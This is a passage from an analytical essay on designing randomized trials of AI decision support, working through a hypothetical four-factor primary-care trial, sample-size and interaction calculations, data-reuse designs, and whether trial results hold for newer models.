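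Randomized experiments provide better evidence about learning, though most of it covers less than an hour. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had people solve fraction problems with or without GPT-5, then took the AI away without warning for the last three problems. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to complete two tasks using an unfamiliar programming library, with or without an AI assistant, and then take a quiz without AI. The developers' average scores come from PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity*.

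| Randomized experiment | Unaided score after AI | Unaided score after no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% |
| Programming quiz | 50% | 67% |

The first fractions result is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but weak participants with AI could pass that test by copying its answers. The rule excluded 43 of 163 people without AI and only 6 of 191 with it. The second experiment tested everyone before the AI appeared, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. People who had used AI also skipped more of the final problems in the first experiment, but not significantly more in the second. Participants earned nothing extra for right answers, so some may have been less willing to try once the AI was gone.

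In both papers, the people without AI got more practice working unaided, so the gaps show that people with AI learned less or tried less hard, not that experts lose skills acquired over years. The programming result may still matter for decision support, because the quiz tested whether developers could read code and find errors in it, which is close to the skill of checking AI output. If juniors learn with AI and never become good at checking, they could remain the kind of user that AI will harm, according to the model by Huang and colleagues. The developers with AI also did not finish significantly faster.

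How people use the AI may matter, but the evidence on this is weaker. In the second fractions experiment, people who mostly asked for answers later solved 65% of problems, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints. They chose how to use the AI, so this comparison is observational even though the experiment was randomized. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) randomized the cost of AI help with logic puzzles, but participants still chose whether to ask for help, so its comparison of later performance is also observational. People who had asked for help later solved 3.42 items a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. Trattner describes stronger evidence from an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in high-school mathematics. Unrestricted AI lowered later unaided scores, while a version designed as a tutor avoided most of the harm.

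AI can also improve skill. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, trainees practised stitching kidney tissue while an AI showed them an expert's movements, and they still did better than a control group when the guidance was off. The fall in first red alerts in Kenya also suggests that skill improved, although those clinicians still had the assistant and knew it would check their work. People may learn more from guidance that shows them how to do a task, or corrects them after they try it, than from an answer they can copy.

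None of these studies let experienced professionals use AI for months, removed it at random and tracked outcomes for the people they served. A double wedge trial could do that for colonoscopy by randomly choosing when each endoscopist starts and stops using the detector. Detecting a fall as large as the one in Poland would take at least 820 unassisted procedures by endoscopists who had just stopped using the detector and 820 by endoscopists who had never started. Allowing for differences between endoscopists would require more.

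## A four-factor trial worked through

The colonoscopy trial would vary only whether doctors have the AI. None of the trials discussed so far varied model behaviour, verification effort, user expertise and downstream loss together while also measuring an outcome. The design below does this for AI advice in primary care.

Suppose a network of clinics already has an assistant that comments on diagnoses and prescriptions as clinicians type. The network's managers are considering making the assistant withhold low-confidence advice and displaying the evidence for its advice on the same screen. Nobody knows whether either change would help, and no clinician would receive deliberately wrong advice about a real patient, so an ethics board could reasonably approve the trial.

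| Factor | Two levels | What decides the level |
|---|---|---|
| Model behaviour | Always advises, or withholds doubtful advice | Chance, for each clinician |
| Verification cost | Names the guideline (slow check), or displays the relevant passage and lines of the patient's record (quick check) | Chance, for each clinician |
| Checking skill | Weaker or stronger half of clinicians | A test before the trial |
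| Downstream loss | Lower-risk or higher-risk case | A fixed rule, before the advice appears |

The two randomized factors make four arms, all with the same underlying model. The trial randomizes clinicians within each clinic and skill group, which spreads each clinic's patients fairly evenly across the arms, unlike in Kenya, where some clinics had most of their patients in one arm. Clinicians keep the same version for three months, so the trial estimates average effects over that period. These averages combine first reactions with the effects of repeated use, which Wang and Baiocchi separate.

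Every arm has the assistant, so the trial can't show whether having it is better than not having it. A fifth arm without the assistant would show this, but it would require a quarter more patients, and some clinicians might refuse to give up the tool, as METR's programmers did.

### Measuring skill and risk beforehand

Before the trial, each clinician reviews 40 written cases with AI advice, which contains a serious error in 20 of the cases. The score is the number of errors caught, minus a penalty for rejecting good advice, since a clinician who rejected all advice would catch every error.

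A short test would put many clinicians in the wrong group. Suppose strong checkers catch 70% of errors and weak ones 40%, and ignore the penalty. A test with ten errors and a pass mark of six misclassifies about one clinician in six. Any interaction with skill then looks about a third smaller, so the trial needs about twice as many patients to detect it as it would with a perfect test. Lengthening the test would cost far less than doubling the trial. With 20 errors and a pass mark of 12, the test misclassifies one clinician in 12, and the trial needs 44% more patients than with a perfect test.

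The record system uses the patient's age and the nurse's measurements to classify each case by risk before the clinician opens the file. In this example, a fifth of patients are higher-risk, and 6% of them have a treatment failure, compared with 1% of the others. This makes the overall rate 2.0%, the same as in the comparison arm in Kenya.

Classifying cases after the advice could create a false benefit. Suppose that classifying 1,000 patients before the advice would put 200 in the higher-risk group, with 12 treatment failures, and 800 in the lower-risk group, with eight. The assistant then prompts clinicians to note more danger signs, which moves 100 moderately ill patients, three of whom fail treatment, into the higher-risk group. The failure rate drops from 6% to 5% in the higher-risk group and from 1% to 0.7% in the lower-risk group, although no patient is better off.

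### One primary outcome and one weighted by loss

The primary outcome is treatment failure within 14 days, defined as a return visit with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency or hospital care, a life-threatening event, or death. Unlike the Kenyan definition, this definition excludes process measures such as inappropriate prescriptions, so the failure rate might be slightly below 2.0%.

The second outcome weights each failure by the harm done. Researchers would ask patients about the weights beforehand, but suppose a return visit counts as 1, a hospital stay as 10 and a death as 100. (The trial reports needless drugs and referrals separately, because experts would have to judge them from the notes.)

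The loss-weighted outcome is closer to what patients care about, but it is very noisy. Agweyu and colleagues recorded 27 hospital stays and six deaths. At similar rates, deaths would account for about 95% of the variance in the weighted outcome. Detecting a 25% fall in it would take about 126,000 patients per arm in a two-arm trial, even if patients' results were independent. The trial report should therefore include this outcome with its interval, but a clear answer is unlikely. The outcome is mainly useful as a warning if the trial finds opposite effects on the two outcomes.

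### The regression

For patient i of clinician j, let Y be 1 if treatment fails and 0 if not:

Y_ij = β₀ + β_B·B_j + β_V·V_j + β_S·S_j + β_R·R_ij
+ β_BV·B_j·V_j + β_BS·B_j·S_j + β_VS·V_j·S_j
+ β_BR·B_j·R_ij + β_VR·V_j·R_ij + β_SR·S_j·R_ij + u_j + e_ij

B is +½ if the assistant withholds doubtful advice and −½ if it always advises. V is +½ for quick checks and −½ for slow ones, and S is +½ for strong checkers and −½ for weak ones. R is 0.8 for higher-risk patients and −0.2 for the others, so it averages zero. u_j allows for some clinicians having more failures than others, and e_ij is the remaining variation. A full analysis would also include a term for each clinic.

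| Coefficient | Meaning | Invented result, in points |
|---|---|---|
| β₀ | Average failure rate over all arms | 1.7 |
| β_B | Average effect of withholding doubtful advice | −0.1 |
| β_V | Average effect of quick checks | −0.5 |
| β_S | Strong checkers' failure rate minus weak checkers' | −0.4 |
| β_R | Higher-risk patients' failure rate minus lower-risk patients' | +4.4 |
| β_BV | Change in the effect of quick checks when the assistant withholds doubtful advice | +0.3 |
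| β_BS | Effect of withholding with strong checkers minus its effect with weak ones | +0.1 |
| β_VS | Effect of quick checks with strong checkers minus their effect with weak ones | −0.5 |
| β_BR | Effect of withholding in higher-risk cases minus its effect in lower-risk ones | −0.2 |
| β_VR | Effect of quick checks in higher-risk cases minus their effect in lower-risk ones | −1.25 |
| β_SR | Change in the gap between strong and weak checkers when the case is higher-risk | −0.8 |

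The effect of quick checks is the average effect plus half the interaction for strong checkers, and minus half for weak ones. That gives −0.5 + ½ × (−0.5) = −0.75 points for strong checkers and −0.25 for weak ones. The positive β_BV is plausible because an assistant that withholds doubtful advice leaves fewer errors for a check to catch. Only B and V are randomized, so β_S, β_R and β_SR are not causal effects, and we can't conclude from β_VS that checking skill itself makes quick checks work better for some clinicians.

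If the levels were coded 0 and 1, β_V would be the effect of quick checks only where every other factor is 0, as Gelman (2023) explains in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*. Readers often mistake such a figure for an average effect. *On Randomization-based and Regression-based Inferences for 2^K Factorial Designs* (2016) shows that for balanced factorial trials, regression gives the same inferences as a direct analysis of the random assignment. So a reader could check β_B, β_V and β_BV, at least roughly, by comparing the arms' average failure rates.

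### What happens if the interactions are left out

Researchers often drop the interaction terms, which makes the results look more precise. Suppose the true failure rates are these:

| | Slow check | Quick check |
|---|---|---|
| Always advises | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Withholds doubtful advice | 2.0% | 1.0% |

A regression without the interaction would estimate that each change lowers failures by 0.5 points. That is correct as an average over the trial, but a clinic that relied on it and added only quick checks to its current assistant would gain nothing.

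In *Factorial Designs, Model Selection, and (Incorrect) Inference in Randomized Experiments*, Muralidharan, Romero and Wüthrich (2025) found that 19 of 27 factorial experiments published in five leading economics journals between 2007 and 2017 ignored interactions. When the researchers added interactions, more than half of the results from those 19 experiments lost statistical significance.

This does not mean that half the results were false, because a real effect can lose significance when the interaction is included. The effect of quick checks on the present assistant is then estimated from only two of the four arms, so its standard error is about 1.4 times as large. But if an experiment's conclusions depend on the interaction being zero, there should be evidence that it is, and few experiments are large enough to provide that evidence. The primary-care trial should therefore report the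 failure rate in each of the four arms as well as the averages.

### How many patients

For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% level, each half of the trial needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.0344 / 0.000025, or about 10,800 patients. The Kenyan researchers planned for a fall to 1%, which by the same formula takes only about 2,300 patients, so halving the effect makes the trial almost five times as large.

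Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so the number of patients must be multiplied by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per clinician and ρ is the intra-cluster correlation, which measures that similarity. With 94 patients per clinician, as in Kenya, and a correlation of 0.01, the design effect is 1.93. The trial would then need 41,700 patients instead of 21,600, and about 443 clinicians.

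The correlation is a guess, and the number of patients required depends on it. Agweyu and colleagues assumed a design effect of 1.5 with about 90 patients per clinician, which implies a correlation near 0.006. That would cut the total in this example to about 33,000 patients, while a correlation of 0.02 would raise it to 62,000. Running the trial longer only partly makes up for having fewer clinicians. Doubling the patients per clinician would reduce the clinicians needed from 443 to 330 but raise the number of patients to 62,000. At a correlation of 0.01, no trial with fewer than 216 clinicians could reach this precision, however long it ran.

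Detecting an interaction between two factors usually takes far more patients than detecting one factor's average effect. The estimate of an average effect compares two halves of the trial and has a standard error of 2σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome and N is the total number of patients. The estimate of an interaction between two evenly split factors compares four quarters and has a standard error of 4σ/√N. If the interaction is as large as the average effect, the trial needs four times as many patients to detect it. If it is half as large, the trial needs 16 times as many.

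| Quantity to detect | Effect of quick checks with strong and weak checkers | Patients | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect, 0.5 points | – | 41,700 | 443 |
| Interaction twice as large | −1.0 and 0 | 41,700 | 443 |
| Interaction as large | −0.75 and −0.25 | 167,000 | 1,770 |
| Interaction half as large | −0.625 and −0.375 | 667,000 | 7,090 |

*Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* gives an example of the same pattern, in which the total sample size rises from 664 to 2,656 and then 10,624 as the interaction shrinks from twice the main effect to equal to it and then half of it.

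A trial with 41,700 patients would have a 29% chance of detecting an interaction as large as the average effect, and a 10% chance of detecting one that was half that size. Gelman calculates that, for the smaller interaction, statistically significant estimates would average more than three times the true value. Managers who acted on the size of such an estimate would be worse off than if they had no estimate.

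*How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* points out that the likely size of an interaction depends on its shape. Gelman's factor of 16 assumes the treatment works in much the same way for everyone. But the model by Huang and colleagues predicts that a modest cut in verification cost helps strong checkers and does nothing for weak ones. If so, the interaction is twice the average effect and 41,700 patients are enough. A larger cut would help both groups, which is better for patients but makes the interaction harder to detect.

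Interactions with risk can also be easier to detect, because each clinician sees both kinds of patient and differences between clinicians largely cancel out. If quick checks prevent a quarter of failures in both groups, the failure rate falls from 6% to 4.5% in higher-risk cases and from 1% to 0.75% in the others. The interaction is then −1.25 percentage points, and a trial with 41,700 patients would have roughly a 70% chance of detecting it. Because the relative reduction is the same in both groups, this interaction comes entirely from the higher starting rate and would not mean that clinicians check more carefully when patients have more to lose. Researchers should state in advance whether they will compare percentage points or ratios.

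### Ways to manage with fewer patients

The easiest remedy is to name one or two interactions in advance. If researchers tested all six in the regression at the 5% level, they would have about a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. Correcting for six tests while keeping the same power would take 54% more patients. In this trial, researchers should probably name β_VS, since theory predicts its direction and perhaps its shape. But theory may lead them to name the wrong interaction, and naming one doesn't reduce the basic fourfold or sixteenfold increase in patients needed to detect it.

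A fractional design leaves out some combinations. In an earlier working paper, Muralidharan and colleagues recommend leaving the combined arm empty when researchers mainly want the effect of each change alone. Each remaining arm then gets a third more patients, but the trial can no longer show whether the two changes work better together, which was a reason for running it. A four-factor trial that used a standard half of the 16 combinations could not separate the interaction of any two factors from the interaction of the other two. Researchers would have fewer versions to build and test, but they would need just as many patients.

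**Process measures** are more frequent than health outcomes, so they need fewer patients. If quick checks raised the share of patients who receive the right treatment from 70% to 75%, about 19,300 patients would be enough to detect an interaction as large as that effect, even with clustering. But better process may not mean better health, as with the kidney alerts, so process measures are best used to explain health outcomes rather than replace them.

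Enrolling only higher-risk patients would cut the number of follow-up calls to a fifth, because detecting a fall from 6% to 4.5% takes about 8,200 patients instead of 41,700. But each clinician sees only about 19 such patients in three months, so the trial would still need about 430 clinicians. It would also not measure the effect on the other four fifths of patients, for whom even a small delay from extra checking might outweigh the benefit.

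An adaptive trial drops arms that are doing badly and assigns later patients to the remaining arms. This is feasible here because outcomes arrive within two weeks. Halfway through, however, an arm with a true failure rate of 1.5% would have about a 5% chance of looking worse than an arm with a true rate of 2.0%. Dropping an arm also removes one of the four rates needed to estimate the interaction, and clinicians who moved to another arm would keep the habits they formed in their first.

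### Reusing data from an earlier trial

Even if the network could find 41,700 patients once, it could hardly do so for every new version of the assistant. In *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models*, Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose a design called BRIDGE that reuses part of an earlier trial. It applies to trials in which an AI flags patients as high-risk and a random subset of those patients get an extra intervention, such as a scan.

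Researchers first run the new model on the records of patients from the old trial. If both models flag a patient, that patient's result counts again. The researchers then recruit new patients mainly from those whom only the new model flags. If c is the share of the new model's flagged patients whom the old model also flags, the effect is

effect = c × (effect in patients both models flag) + (1 − c) × (effect in patients only the new model flags)

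If each trial would normally need N patients and both models flag the same number of people, the new trial has to recruit only N × (1 − c) patients.

The saving depends on how similar the models are. Nercessian and colleagues compared the 5% of cases that each model ranked as most at risk:

| New model predicts | Old model | Overlap, c |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | Earlier model with the same target | 46.6% |
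| Breast cancer | Model of breast density | 2.5% |
| Serious heart events | Another model with the same target | 49.6% |
| Serious heart events | Model of long-term heart deaths | 14.2% |
| Sepsis | Same type of model with less information | 64.8% |

They then planned a hypothetical trial of MRI scans for women at high risk of breast cancer. A conventional design needs 20,392 women. Reusing 9,503 from a completed trial of the earlier model leaves 10,889 to recruit and saves about $2.85 million in scans. These figures are calculations, and the saving has yet to be tested in a real pair of trials.

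BRIDGE requires similar patients, the same outcome measures, the same care after a flag, and clinicians who respond to flags in the same way. Nercessian and colleagues provide a checklist for these conditions. One could fail, they note, if more high-risk women now take tamoxifen to prevent cancer, because the old trial's cancer rate would then be too high for today's patients. A lucky result in the first trial also carries over into the second, so the two together are weaker evidence than two separate trials.

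The design fits the primary-care assistant poorly. Two language models rarely write the same advice, and two red alerts about the same child may recommend different drugs. Researchers would need to define agreement by the differences that affect the patient, and perhaps nobody knows which ones do.

BRIDGE also assumes that identical predictions lead to identical outcomes, whichever model made them. Chen and Oberst (2025) doubt this in *Just Trial Once*, because clinicians who have seen many false alarms may ignore a correct one. The four-arm trial could test the assumption, because both of the assistant's behaviours produce the same advice when it is confident. If failure rates in those cases differ between the two behaviours by more than chance, clinicians are responding to the assistant's record as well as to its advice. The software would have to log which advice the cautious version would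 have withheld, even in the arms that display everything.

### Fixing the version and the plan

The assistant should not change during the trial. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026), a theoretical paper about AI systems that analyse studies, defines a version strictly enough for this purpose. Under its definition, changing the prompt, a tool, the model or a threshold creates a new version, and so does a memory that grows from case to case. A fixed version can still word its advice differently on two runs, because language models choose words partly at random.

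Agweyu and colleagues held most of these things constant. They used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, with set limits on randomness and length, and a version-controlled prompt that they published in full. The primary-care trial should do the same but allow for emergencies. If the assistant starts recommending a dangerous dose, the developers should correct it in all four arms at once, record the time of the change, and report results from before and after it.

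For each visit, the software should log:

- the version, the risk class and what the clinician had typed
- the advice displayed, and any advice withheld
- the time the advice was on screen, and the evidence opened
- the clinician's plan before and after the advice

The first of these would reveal mistakes like one in Kenya, where a configuration error gave some clinicians in the comparison arm access to the assistant, affecting 45 visits before staff corrected it. The logs would also serve as a manipulation check by showing whether clinicians with quick checks find the evidence faster than those with slow ones.

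Before the first patient enrols, researchers should publicly register the plan, including the outcome definitions, loss weights, pass mark for the skill test, regression and named interactions. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) notes that AI conferences do not require this, and proposes that they at least make researchers declare whether they registered. The rules for medical trials are usually stricter, and Agweyu and colleagues registered their trial.

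The plan should also cover patients who see more than one clinician. In the Kenya trial, about 5% of patients did, and just over half of those saw clinicians from both arms. The researchers left all of these patients out of the main analysis. With four arms, about three quarters of patients who see more than one clinician would cross between arms. Excluding them could bias the result, because they may be sicker or may have received poor advice from the first clinician. Counting every patient in the first clinician's arm would be safer.

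CONSORT-AI, a checklist published in 2020 for reporting such trials, covers the AI's version, its input data, the expertise its users need, how its output contributed to decisions and an analysis of its errors. SPIRIT-AI is the counterpart for trial protocols. Agweyu and colleagues followed CONSORT-AI and an older checklist for cluster trials. Researchers running the four-factor trial would also need to follow the 2023 extension of CONSORT for factorial trials, and the general CONSORT and SPIRIT checklists, which both have 2025 editions. Even for a two-arm trial, it would be useful to report all four factors: the AI's error rate on local cases, the time a check takes, the users' skill at checking and the harm a typical mistake does. Other researchers could then judge whether their own clinics are similar.

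### Does the result hold for the next model?

By the time the trial ends, the clinics will probably want a newer model. Agweyu and colleagues call their result a "temporal benchmark" rather than a fixed estimate of what AI can do. A newer model could be more accurate and still be worse for patients.

Chen and Oberst show with a simulation why that can be wrong. Their invented patients fall into four equal groups, and doctors already watch the sickest group closely, so alerts about them do little good. From their formulas, two new models would perform as follows:

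| Model | Accuracy at predicting disease | Patients who survive |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts for the two sickest groups | 62.5% | 48% |
| Alerts for all but the sickest group | 47.5% | 71% |

The less accurate model saves more lives because it alerts doctors to patients they would otherwise have neglected.

Chen and Oberst use the old trial to estimate a range for a new model's effect. Where the new model gives the same output as a model in the trial gave for similar patients, the trial's results help narrow the range. They assume that the same alert does at least as much good when it comes from a better model. Where no model in the trial gave that output for similar patients, they allow for anything from the best to the worst possible outcome. They therefore recommend including several models in a trial, so that more of a future model's outputs will match ones already tested.

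For rare outcomes, these limits can be too wide to help. Suppose a new assistant gives the same advice as the old one in 90% of visits, and treatment fails for 1.5% of the patients in those visits. In the other 10%, it might fail for anywhere from none to all of the patients, so the overall failure rate could be anywhere from 1.35% to 11.35%. Even if researchers were sure that treatment would fail for no more than 10% of the patients in those remaining visits, the range would be 1.35% to 2.35%, which is wider than the half-point effect the trial was designed to detect.

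Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, narrow the range by assuming that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than a wrong one. They also assume that trust makes correct advice more helpful and wrong advice more harmful. A trial of two models can refute the first assumption if patients do better with the model that was wrong about them. Passing this test does not prove the assumption, which could well fail in practice. In the sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, some poor recommendations still led physicians to a good plan similar to the one recommended. The method also requires the correct diagnosis for every patient, which primary care often never establishes.

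Knowing why a change worked may therefore be more useful than a formal limit. Suppose the old assistant gives harmful advice in 50 of every 1,000 visits. Clinicians catch 20 of these errors with slow checks and 40 with quick ones, and a quarter of the uncaught errors lead to treatment failure. Quick checks prevent five more failures per 1,000 visits than slow checks do. If a new model gives harmful advice in only ten visits per 1,000 and clinicians catch the same proportion of errors with each type of check, quick checks prevent only one more.

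That forecast depends on clinicians checking as carefully as before, and they may check less once they notice that the assistant is usually right. Researchers could test this on written cases with planted errors, using a few hundred clinicians and no patients. If the catch rates had changed much, the old trial would be a poor guide to the new model, and the network would have good reason to pay for a new trial.
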